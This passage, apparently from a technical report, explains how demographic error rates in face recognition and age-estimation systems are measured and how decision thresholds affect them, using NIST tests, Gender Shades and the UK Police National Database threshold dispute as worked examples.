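4. Compare the training and test gap for each group, using the validation set until the model is final. If accuracy is high in training and low on new people, the model has probably memorised the group, and more people or stronger regularisation may help. If accuracy is low on both, as it was for blond men with the strong penalty, the developer needs to give the group more weight. Gaps can differ widely even after regularisation. In a test on bird photos, Sagawa and colleagues found a gap of 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. But a small gap doesn't prove that the answers are right, since the same annotators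 may have mislabelled both sets.

5. Keep a sealed test and use it once. Someone other than the people training the model should hold it, as NIST does with its photos. This catches tuning to the test, including lucky choices in step 3. It stops working once developers start to adjust their models in response to the results. The people who hold the test should also report results by group. Sagawa and colleagues had to make their own test set for a language task because the official one was available only through online leaderboards, which gave no results by group.

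Yang and colleagues found that improving a model's result for the worst group also tends to lower precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct. Accuracy doesn't show this drop. Suppose a hair-colour classifier is right for 156 of the 180 blond men in the CelebA test but also labels 5% of the 7,535 other men blond. That adds 377 men, so about 70% of the men it calls blond are not. Similarly, an age check could pass more adults from a small group but also pass so many of the group's children that a "yes" is no longer good evidence of age.

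## Measuring error rates for each group

To test a classifier by group, testers run it on people whose correct category they already know, divide those people by traits such as sex, age and ancestry, and calculate each error rate for each group. They apply the same threshold to everyone, as they would in use. The results depend heavily on which photos the testers use, which errors they count and how many people are in each group.

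### Gender Shades and the services of 2017

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* made this kind of test widely known. They tested commercial sex classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouping the faces by both sex and skin tone. The classifiers' error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, while none exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Grouping the results only by sex or only by skin tone would have hidden much of this difference.

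Microsoft soon greatly improved its results for Black women by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. IBM disputed the outside audit's finding of a 35% error rate and said its own replication suggested 3.5%, according to the Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*. The replication is weak evidence against the audit because IBM was testing its own product.

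The association, which represents security companies, also objects that people often cite *Gender Shades* as proof that face recognition misidentifies dark-skinned women about 35% of the time. It is right that the study doesn't show this. A service that labels a woman "male" has not matched her with a stranger, so the 34.7% is not a false match rate. But the objection doesn't weaken the study as evidence about classifiers. A classifier sold in 2017 mislabeled the gender of about a third of one group and almost nobody in another. The software's age is a better reason for caution, because the figures don't describe any service on sale today.

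### NIST's age estimation test

Much newer results are available for age estimators. By August 2025, Hanaoka and colleagues had tested 33 algorithms on about eleven million photos from four US government sources. NIST's *daon_001*, a results page for one algorithm, describes how officials took the photos. The table also lists the mean absolute error of three algorithms for people aged 18 to 24.

| Photos | How officials took them | Regula | Yoti | Inbut |
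|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | By US police after an arrest, often 480 by 640 pixels | 2.0 years | 2.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Immigration applications | In US offices, with a plain background and no glasses | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Border crossings | With an officer's webcam, often at an angle or in poor light | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Visa applications | At US consulates in Mexico, some from printed photos | 2.6 | 3.1 | 10.5 |

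Inbut's algorithm was more accurate than Yoti's on the border photos but far less accurate on the visa photos, so no single ranking holds for every use. The border and application photos show people with the same demographic mix, which suggests that the lower quality of the border photos caused most of their extra error. Between NIST's 2014 and 2024 tests, the lowest mean absolute error on the visa photos fell from 4.3 years to 3.1.

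Testers also need to count the faces that an algorithm fails to process. Jumio's algorithm gave no estimate for 4.3% of the border photos of 18- to 24-year-olds. If those failures were concentrated in one group, the average error on the remaining photos would make the algorithm look better for that group than it is.

The mean absolute error is a poor guide to how an algorithm will perform in an age check, because it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. On the application photos, the second entries from ROC and Neurotechnology both had a mean absolute error of 3.2 years for people aged 18 to 24. At a threshold of 25, ROC's algorithm passed 6.8% of 17-year-olds and Neurotechnology's passed 16.9%. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also report Challenge-25, the false positive rate at a threshold of 25.

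That rate rises steeply with age. Yoti's July 2025 entry passed 1.0% of 14-year-olds, 1.7% of 15-year-olds, 3.9% of 16-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds. A single figure for "children aged 14 to 17" therefore depends on the mix of ages in the test:

70% aged 14, and 10% each aged 15, 16 and 17: 0.7 × 1.0% + 0.1 × (1.7% + 3.9% + 6.7%) = 1.9%

70% aged 17, and 10% each aged 14, 15 and 16: 0.7 × 6.7% + 0.1 × (1.0% + 1.7% + 3.9%) = 5.4%

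A vendor could nearly triple its published error rate, or cut it by almost two-thirds, without changing the algorithm. A buyer should ask for the error rate at each year of age, especially the year just below the legal limit.

### Results by sex and region of birth

Of the 33 algorithms, 30 passed girls aged 14 to 17 more often than boys. Yoti's July 2025 entry passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. The girls and boys in the photos may differ in age, which could affect the exact ratio, but Hanaoka and colleagues found the same general pattern among 17-year-olds alone.

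The study uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. It doesn't measure skin tone from photos, partly because algorithms should also respond to other features, such as the jaw and cheekbones. The six regions are East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, South Asia, South-East Asia and East Asia. None covers people born in the United States, Latin America or the Middle East.

The next table shows the share of 17-year-olds from three regions that each of four algorithms passed at a threshold of 25. The Gini coefficient in the last column measures inequality between the six groups, where 0 means that all six have the same rate.

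| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics (001) | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.81 |
| Cognitec (000) | 8% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.74 |
| Cyberlink (001) | 10% | 3.4% | 3% | 4% | 2.0% | 2% | 0.38 |
| Hzailu (001) | 39% | 40% | 66% | 55% | 34% | 44% | 0.15 |

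Of the 33 algorithms, Innovatrics's had the second-lowest mean absolute error on these photos for people aged 18 to 24. Yet it passed about one in six girls born in East Africa, compared with about one in fifty boys born there. A website used by many East African families would get much less protection from it than one would expect from its average error.

Hzailu's algorithm has by far the lowest Gini coefficient in the table and is the worst choice for every group. Its error rates are fairly equal because they are all very high.

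### The newest age estimation figures

The best results have improved since NIST's first round in May 2024. The six developers' algorithms in that round differed significantly in accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Hanaoka and colleagues report that those algorithms passed between 4.7% and 35.3% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25. By August 2025, the lowest rate was 1.9%, from Idemia. In the update of 15 May 2026, Biometric Update gives the lowest rate as 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 point, from a new Dermalog entry. This appears to be the same measure, and if so, the margin is too wide to show that Dermalog's entry is better than Idemia's. Dermalog's own improvement is much clearer, because its two previous entries passed 13.4% and 15.2%.

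The same update includes Entrust's Onfido algorithm, which had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, the lowest and second-lowest rates in the test so far. An algorithm that tends to estimate women as older than men of the same age would produce this difference and would also pass more underage girls than boys.

Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that algorithm rankings change with the weight given to each age, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold. NIST now measures how error changes with image resolution, using 917,582 mugshots of white people aged 18 to 30, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms fresh focus on interocular distance*. Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, considers the larger mugshots the closest match to phone selfies among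 NIST's images. But results for white people alone can't show whether an algorithm works equally well on other people's selfies, and the sample includes nobody under 18.

### How NIST compares groups in face recognition

To test face recognition algorithms, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compared good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Random pairing would have produced many easy pairs, since even a poor algorithm can tell a young man from an old woman. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate was 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000. It then measured the false match rate at that threshold in 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes.

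The Federation of American Scientists analysed the table that NIST published in March 2025. For the leading algorithm, the false match rate was about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65, 358 times as high. Among the ten best algorithms, the rate was on average 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

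False negative rates usually differ much less between groups than false positive rates do. In its 2019 test, NIST found that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. NIST measures false negatives by comparing good portraits with medium-quality photos from airport immigration desks.

The two errors have different causes. Two photos of the same person may get a low similarity score because one photo is poor quality. The camera may underexpose dark skin, overexpose pale skin or, because of its height, capture very tall and very short people at an angle. Better lighting and adjustable cameras can reduce these errors.

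False matches occur even between excellent photos. NIST attributes them mainly to similarity between faces, and says that a group can have higher scores in general if the training data contained too few of its members. A small shift in scores can have a very large effect when the threshold is strict. Suppose that the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average for group A:

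| Average score for the group | Share of pairs above the threshold | Compared with group A |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.003% | 1 |
| One standard deviation higher | 0.13% | 43 times |
| Two standard deviations higher | 2.3% | about 720 times |

Real scores don't follow this curve exactly, but the example shows how an algorithm can have a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 overall and 1 in 50 for one group. The ratio between the groups' rates also depends on the threshold. If the threshold were only two standard deviations above group A's average, the group in the second row would have a rate of 15.9%, only about seven times group A's 2.3%.

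### Searches of a database

When police or border officials search a database, a group's false positives also depend on how many of its members the database contains. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, gives an example from a test database of about 350,000 people. When one algorithm searched for women who weren't in the database, it returned a false match about 200 times as often for women born in East Asia, and about 19 times as often for West African women, as it did for Eastern European women.

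The database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches are with people of the same sex and region, dividing by the relative number of people gives a rough comparison for each pair of faces:

East Asian women: 200 ÷ (94,115 ÷ 27,994) = about 60 times

West African women: 19 ÷ (10,675 ÷ 27,994) = about 50 times

The algorithm may therefore be almost equally likely to confuse two people within either group, and West African women may have had fewer false matches mainly because the database contained fewer of them. In a database with more West African women, their false positive identification rate would rise. The calculation assumes that the algorithm searches by comparing faces one at a time, though NIST notes that some algorithms don't, and that each group has about the same number of photos per person.

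### Ratios, differences and the Gini coefficient

Testers can summarise the differences between groups in several ways:

difference = highest rate − lowest rate

worst-to-best ratio = highest rate ÷ lowest rate

maximum over geometric mean = highest rate ÷ geometric mean of all rates

Gini coefficient = average difference between two groups' rates ÷ (2 × average rate)

The geometric mean of four rates is the fourth root of their product. The table shows each measure for three invented systems, each tested on four groups.

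| False matches per 100,000 pairs, by group | Difference | Worst-to-best ratio | Maximum over geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 7 | 8 | 2.8 | 0.51 |
| 0.1, 2, 4, 8 | 7.9 | 80 | 5.0 | 0.61 |
| 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 | 300 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.07 |

The second system is better than the first for one group and the same for the others, but its worst-to-best ratio is ten times as high. The third system looks the fairest on every measure except the difference, although it makes over a hundred times as many mistakes on the worst-off group as either of the other two.

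*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026), for example, tested whether general AI models that accept both images and text can do face recognition. It gave nine open models two face images at a time and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the images were to show the same person. The best model, FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had specialised for faces, had an equal error rate of 5.13% on photos and video frames from IJB-C. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are the same. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small general model, had a rate of 33.69%. Yet the Gini coefficient for ethnic groups was higher for FaceLLM-8B (0.092) than for Qwen2-VL-2B (0.059).

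All the models did worse on RFW, where even FaceLLM-8B had an equal error rate of 29.46%. On IJB-C, white people had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in five of the eight models that gave usable scores, which is unusual for face recognition. The models had only two to eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest general models of 2026. They do show that developers can't assume a general model will have the same weak points as a dedicated one.

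The international standard for such tests is ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024. According to Öztürk and colleagues, it calls for testers to report differences and ratios in both false match and false non-match rates for each group, but doesn't prescribe a single fairness score. According to NIST's slides, it mandates both the Gini coefficient and the maximum over geometric mean. The two descriptions are compatible if the standard requires several measures without making any one of them decisive. A buyer also needs the underlying rates, since a summary measure doesn't show which group has the highest rate or how high it is.

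### How many people a test needs

A test with few people from a group says little about that group, even if the classifier gets all of them right. Suppose that it makes no mistakes on 20 people. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^20. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

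The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 14%. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of people gives nearly the same limit as the exact calculation.

| People tested, with no errors | The true error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

The groups that most need a reliable test are often the hardest to find in large enough numbers. If a developer tests 1,000 people and 2% of them belong to a small group, the test includes only 20 members of that group. About ten of them will be women, and even if the classifier makes no errors on those ten, its true error rate for women in the group could still be 26%.

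NIST's test has the same problem for some groups. Hanaoka and colleagues give several algorithms' false positive rate for Eastern European boys aged 17 as "0.000 ± 0.000". The margin is zero only because a common formula for it gives zero whenever there are no errors, however few photos were tested. For the same boys, Hzailu's rate was 44%, plus or minus 5 points. That margin implies that NIST tested about 100 to 400 photos, depending on how it calculated the margin, so the true rates for the algorithms with no errors could be as high as 1% to 3%.

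Small samples also exaggerate the gap between the best and worst groups. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 5% for each of 12 groups, and the tester has 100 people from each. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 2% and the highest about 9%. The worst-to-best ratio would be more than four, even though the true rates are equal. To check a gap like this, the tester can test new people from those two groups.

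In face recognition tests, a hundred women form 4,950 different pairs, but one woman whose face resembles many others can cause a large share of the false matches, so the result is less certain than the number of pairs suggests. Measuring error rates at strict thresholds requires very large samples. Öztürk and colleagues had about 670 comparisons between African faces in their IJB-C test. At a false match rate of 0.1%, they could expect less than one false match among them, and a ratio based on so few errors is unreliable.

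### Tiny errors and large ratios

The Security Industry Association and the Federation of American Scientists both use NIST's results but draw different conclusions. The association emphasises how rarely the best algorithms fail. In NIST's report of 15 June 2026, the leading algorithm matched 99.94% of same-person pairs of visa photos at a threshold that allows one false match in a million. (The association calls the one-in-a-million figure a false negative rate, but it is the false match rate.) Each of the top 100 algorithms was at least 97.2% accurate even for the worst-performing of the 50 groups, West African women aged 65 to 99.

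The federation emphasises that the false match rate for the same group of women is 358 times the rate for the best-served group, while the association describes their rate as nearly perfect accuracy. The two organisations' figures are closer than they sound. If the association's "accuracy" means the share of different-person pairs that an algorithm correctly rejects, as the context suggests, 97.2% accuracy is a false match rate of 2.8%, or 1 in 36. The federation's figure for the leading algorithm is about 1 in 50.

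How much that rate matters depends on the use. Someone who picks up an older woman's phone gets one comparison, and would usually still be locked out at a false match rate of 1 in 50. In a search that compares a face with 1,000 people from the same group, a rate of 1 in 50 would produce 20 false matches on average, whereas a rate of 1 in 15,000 would produce 0.07. Operators usually set a stricter threshold for searches, which lowers both numbers but doesn't make them equal.

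The association's stronger argument is that some of the data is mislabelled. NIST takes the photos for these comparisons from visa applications, and someone who applies under two names appears in the files as two people. If an algorithm correctly matches that person's photos, NIST counts it as a false match. The association says that such fraud in Somali applications accounted for much of the difference in NIST's 2019 report, and that NIST has since excluded the Somali data. Labelling errors matter a great deal when the overall rate is 3 in 100,000, because mislabelling 1 in 10,000 pairs would make even a perfect algorithm appear to exceed it. But they could explain a rate of 1 in 50 for West African women only if about 1 in 50 pairs labelled as different women showed the same woman, which is hard to believe.

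The association also cites NIST's results for US mugshots, which have more reliable identities and record each person's race. Each of the top 100 algorithms accepted more than 99.5% of same-person pairs for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and white men had the lowest acceptance rate with 99 of the algorithms. This is good evidence that these algorithms rarely fail to recognise Black people in well-taken photos. It doesn't show whether false matches differ between groups, because the association compares the groups at the same false match rate. If it measured that rate separately for each group, as its description suggests, each group in effect had its own threshold, which hides any difference in false matches that would appear if all groups shared one threshold.

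The federation argues that laboratory results make the technology look more accurate than it is in practice, since NIST's portraits are much better than images from a shop's security camera. The best algorithm for searching mugshots had a false negative rate of about 1 in 500, but this rose to about 1 in 30 when it matched kiosk photos to visa photos. Nobody has a large set of surveillance images with known identities and demographic details, so how large the gap between groups is in such images is largely unknown. The federation cites some evidence that gaps grow as the task gets harder. It also reports a much lower estimate from Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, who said that error rates differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5 in practice. Klare gave this figure in a private communication, so outsiders can't check it against NIST's.

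The federation compared successive algorithms from leading companies and found that some companies had reduced both the difference and the ratio between groups' error rates within two or three years. Others had reduced only the difference, as their overall accuracy improved, and for some the ratio had grown. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that gaps between groups remained in NIST's September 2026 results, although the leading companies had changed.

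## Setting the threshold at which a score becomes a decision

If one group's scores tend to be higher than another's, a single threshold gives the two groups different error rates, as it did for groups A and B in the section on training. The deployer can move the threshold to reduce false positives or false negatives, but this increases the other type of error and doesn't remove the difference between the groups' scores.

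### An age check with a threshold of 25

Suppose an age check passes anyone whose estimated age is 25 or more, and estimates for people of the same true age follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 years. If the estimator is unbiased, estimates for 17-year-olds average 17. The threshold is (25 − 17) ÷ 4 = 2 standard deviations above that, so 2.3% of 17-year-olds pass. If the estimator overestimates one group's ages by three years, estimates for that group's 17-year-olds average 20. The threshold is then only 1.25 standard deviations above the average, and 10.6% of them pass.

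The same check stops 40% of 26-year-olds if its age estimates are unbiased and 69% if they are three years too low on average. The table also shows the results for a threshold of 28.

| How the estimator reads the group | 17-year-olds who pass at 25 | 26-year-olds stopped at 25 | 17-year-olds who pass at 28 | 26-year-olds stopped at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly on average | 2.3% | 40% | 0.3% | 69% |
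| Three years too old | 10.6% | 16% | 2.3% | 40% |
| Three years too young | 0.3% | 69% | 0.02% | 89% |

Raising the threshold to 28 gives children whose ages the estimator overestimates the same protection that a threshold of 25 gave children whose ages it estimates correctly. More adults then have to prove their age, and those who already had the most trouble with the check have to do so almost every time. The gap between the 17-year-olds in the top two rows shrinks from 8.3 percentage points to 2.0, but the ratio grows from 4.6 to 7.6, so a vendor and a critic could disagree about whether the disparity shrank, depending on which measure they use.

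A group can also be worse off if its age estimates are right on average but vary more. With a standard deviation of 6 years and a threshold of 25, the check passes 9.1% of the group's 17-year-olds and stops 43% of its 26-year-olds. Both rates are higher than with a standard deviation of 4, and no threshold can bring both down to that level, so the developer has to make the estimates more accurate.

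### The Police National Database

In the UK, a dispute arose over the threshold for face recognition searches of the Police National Database (PND). Police use these searches to compare a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera or phone, with about 19 million custody photos, which officers take of people they have detained. Forces make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system. The software returns the custody photos whose similarity score is above the threshold.

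A false positive in this kind of search mainly puts someone in the database at risk, because they may become a suspect in a stranger's crime. The software usually returns people of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the search picture, so a high false positive rate for pictures of Black women mostly endangers other Black women.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec algorithm that the PND uses. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or people from acting and extras agencies, to search about 180,000 custody photos, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photo of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so anyone the software returned was a false positive.

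Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it would also return somebody in every search for a person who wasn't in the database. The next table shows the effect of adding a threshold, with the false positive identification rate in the last six columns.

| Threshold | Right person returned | All | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
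|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software would wrongly return somebody in 0.4 of every 1,000 searches for white people who are not in the database, compared with 40 for Asian people and 55 for Black people. The figure for Black people combines 4 per 1,000 for men with 99 per 1,000 for women. The rate also differed by age, at 52 per 1,000 for people in their twenties and 1 per 1,000 for people over 41.

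At this threshold, the false positive rate for Black women was about a hundred times the rate for white women. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the ratio is imprecise. The test made about 1,600 searches for absent white people, so 0.04% amounts to roughly one false positive. The rate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers, and its margin of error runs from about 5% to 15%.

At lower thresholds, the software returns more false matches, even though the ratio between the rates for Black and white women is smaller. At 0.70, the rate for Black women was only about five times the rate for white women, but the software returned a false match in 716 of 1,000 searches for Black women.

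Who is falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests it used but would be 9% of the top false matches, while white men account for 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of those matches. If the police searched equally often for all six groups, Black women would be 37% of the top false matches.

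### The threshold the police raised and lowered again

The laboratory gave the Home Office its initial findings in March 2024, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from the Home Office minister Sarah Jones. Wilding and Boffey reported what happened next in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, drawing on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's police forces.

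Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the NPCC ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed its decision the following month. In its documents, the NPCC accepts that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, but describes the search as "a once effective tactic" that now gave results of limited benefit.

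Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, and the Home Office published the test in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

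At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The dispute is about how many of those would have led to the right person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 of every 100 correct matches. If the results were similar for police pictures, most of the lost leads were probably false.

However, the test photos were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred picture from a shop camera tends to get a lower score even against the right person, so a stricter threshold may have removed many correct matches as well. The laboratory notes that the threshold may need to be adjusted for picture quality. To find out how many correct matches the stricter threshold would remove, the police could count the solved cases in which the offender's photo scored between the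 two thresholds.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The Home Office says in its defence that a trained operator and an investigating officer examine every possible match and must look for other evidence before acting. These checks could prevent many false matches from doing harm, but the laboratory tested only the software, so its results can't show how many errors the officers catch.

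The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office does say that, at the operational setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, a rate that high requires a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate was at least 2.7% overall and at least about 10% for Black women. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Home Office's statement that the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances".

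### The replacement algorithm

The PND's software was also old. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated its software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office chose an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national system. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photos.

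Idemia's algorithm, which uses a different scale from Cognitec's, gave much better results. When the right person was in the database, that person's photo always scored at least 3,981. When the person was absent, nobody scored above 3,051. Any threshold between the two therefore gave no errors for any group. If the scores of same-person and different-person pairs don't overlap, a shift in scores between groups causes no errors as long as the threshold lies in the gap.

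Error rates differed between groups at thresholds outside the gap. At 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the laboratory did not find the differences by ethnicity statistically significant. At 7,727, the software found 90.2% of Black women and 96.0% of white men. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", but the test does not support so broad a claim. Jones's later wording, that the algorithm "can be used at settings" without such bias, is accurate.

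Police pictures will often be of lower quality than the test photos, which could lower the scores of true matches into the range of false ones. The PND is also about a hundred times as large as the test database. Comparing a face with more strangers is likely to raise the highest score among them, so the gap between the scores of true and false matches could narrow or disappear. The Home Office says it will base the recommended settings on this test and other evidence, and will monitor accuracy and differences between groups once the software is in use.

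The department had planned operational tests for early 2026. On 25 March 2026, Jones still expected them "in the coming months", with decisions about a wider rollout to follow. The government has committed £26 million to the new system. A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the NPCC. Under the public sector equality duty, the NPCC must consider how the threshold affects different groups. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that police inspectors who examined these searches found the software more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that the old software was probably still in use at the time.

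### How database size multiplies errors

If software compares a search picture separately with each of N faces, and each comparison with a stranger has the same independent chance of a false match, then:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

With 100,000 faces and a false match rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999999^100,000 = 9.5%. For a group with ten times that false match rate, it is 63%.

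| Faces in the database | Chance at 1 in a million | Chance at 10 in a million | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.01 and 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 0.1 and 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 1 and 10 |
| 19,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 19 and 190 |

In a very large database, the false positive identification rate can hide a difference between groups. In the bottom row, a search is almost certain to return a stranger from either group, but it returns ten times as many from one as from the other. Testers should therefore also count how many people each search returns. To keep the chance that a search of 19 million faces returns a false match at 1%, the false match rate for each comparison would have to be about one in 1.9 billion.

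NIST cautions that some algorithms don't search by comparing faces one at a time, and the formula doesn't fit them. Such an algorithm might, for example, adjust its scores to the size of the database. One-to-one error rates then can't predict how often each group will get false matches in a search, so testers have to run actual searches.

The same caution applies to extending the Cognitec results to the full PND. If the formula held and the mix of people stayed the same, the rate of 0.04% for white people at a threshold of 0.80 would rise to about 4% in a database a hundred times as large. The real rate could be higher or lower, because the PND has a different mix of people and the police search with different pictures.

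### A stricter threshold for everyone

A deployer that can't get a better model can raise the threshold for everybody, which doesn't require knowing anyone's group. A sensible method is to set the highest acceptable false positive rate, then find the lowest threshold that keeps every group at or below it. In the age check, a limit of 2.3% for 17-year-olds leads to a threshold of 28.

On the laboratory's photos, raising Cognitec's threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut false positives for Black women from 99 to 12 per 1,000 searches and lost fewer than 2 of every 100 correct matches. Raising it to 0.90 removed the remaining false positives but made misses more unequal. The software then found 99.0% of Asian men but only 83.0% of Black men. A miss may benefit a suspect, but the police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, whose families would want a match.

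### A separate threshold for each group

Separate thresholds can exactly correct an error that shifts all of a group's scores by the same amount. If the age check used a threshold of 28 for the group whose ages it overestimates by three years and 22 for the group whose ages it underestimates by three years, it would pass 2.3% of 17-year-olds and stop 40% of 26-year-olds in every group. Unlike a stricter common threshold, separate thresholds would not make the check harder to pass for adults whose ages it estimates correctly or underestimates.

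However, separate thresholds require the system to know which group each person belongs to. If a website asks, a 17-year-old can claim to belong to the group with the lowest threshold. If it uses another classifier to guess, that classifier's mistakes put people under the wrong threshold. When police search for a match to a picture, they don't know who is in it. Results also differ within groups, as they did between Black men and Black women in the Cognitec test, so a deployer would need many thresholds and enough test data to set each one. Two people with the same score could also get different answers because of their race or sex. Defenders of separate thresholds can reply that a common threshold already gives people different chances of an error because of their race or sex, but the difference in treatment is harder to explain to somebody the system has refused.

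Separate thresholds may not equalise both kinds of error either. If the police had used 0.90 for Black women and 0.80 for white people in the laboratory's test, the false positive rate would have been 0% for Black women and 0.04% for white people. But the software would have found only 90.1% of the Black women, compared with 98.7% of the white people. Separate thresholds look most promising when a reliable document shows the person's group and the groups' scores differ mainly by a constant amount. For example, a passport gate could read the traveller's age from the passport and adjust its threshold.

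### Likelihood ratios instead of a yes or no

Forensic laboratories increasingly report the strength of a match instead of applying a threshold. They convert the score into a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the score if the images show the same person ÷ probability of the score if they show different people

A laboratory can convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which a court can weigh together with the other evidence. To make this conversion, called calibration, the laboratory uses pairs of images that it already knows show the same person or different people. If it calibrates on a mixed population, the ratio will be too high for groups in which strangers tend to get high similarity scores, and too low for other groups.

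Geradts (2026), of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, measured this effect in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, using eight face recognition systems, including a commercial one that forensic laboratories use. He generated images of 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups in passport photos, everyday scenes, security-camera stills and video. Results hardly differed between groups on passport photos. On stills and video, the systems mistook two strangers for the same person two to three times as often as average when the strangers were South Asian, South-East Asian or Afro-Caribbean, and hardly ever when they were European.

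Averaged over seven of the systems, a single calibration overstated the likelihood ratio for Indonesian faces by a factor of 2.1 and understated it for Northern European faces by a factor of 2.6, compared with the average group. If a system reports a ratio of 1,000, the correct value would be about 470 for an Indonesian suspect and 2,600 for a Northern European one. If the other evidence gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that the suspect is the person in the video, a ratio of 1,000 raises the probability to 50%, but the correct probability would be about 32% for the Indonesian suspect and 72% for the Northern European one.

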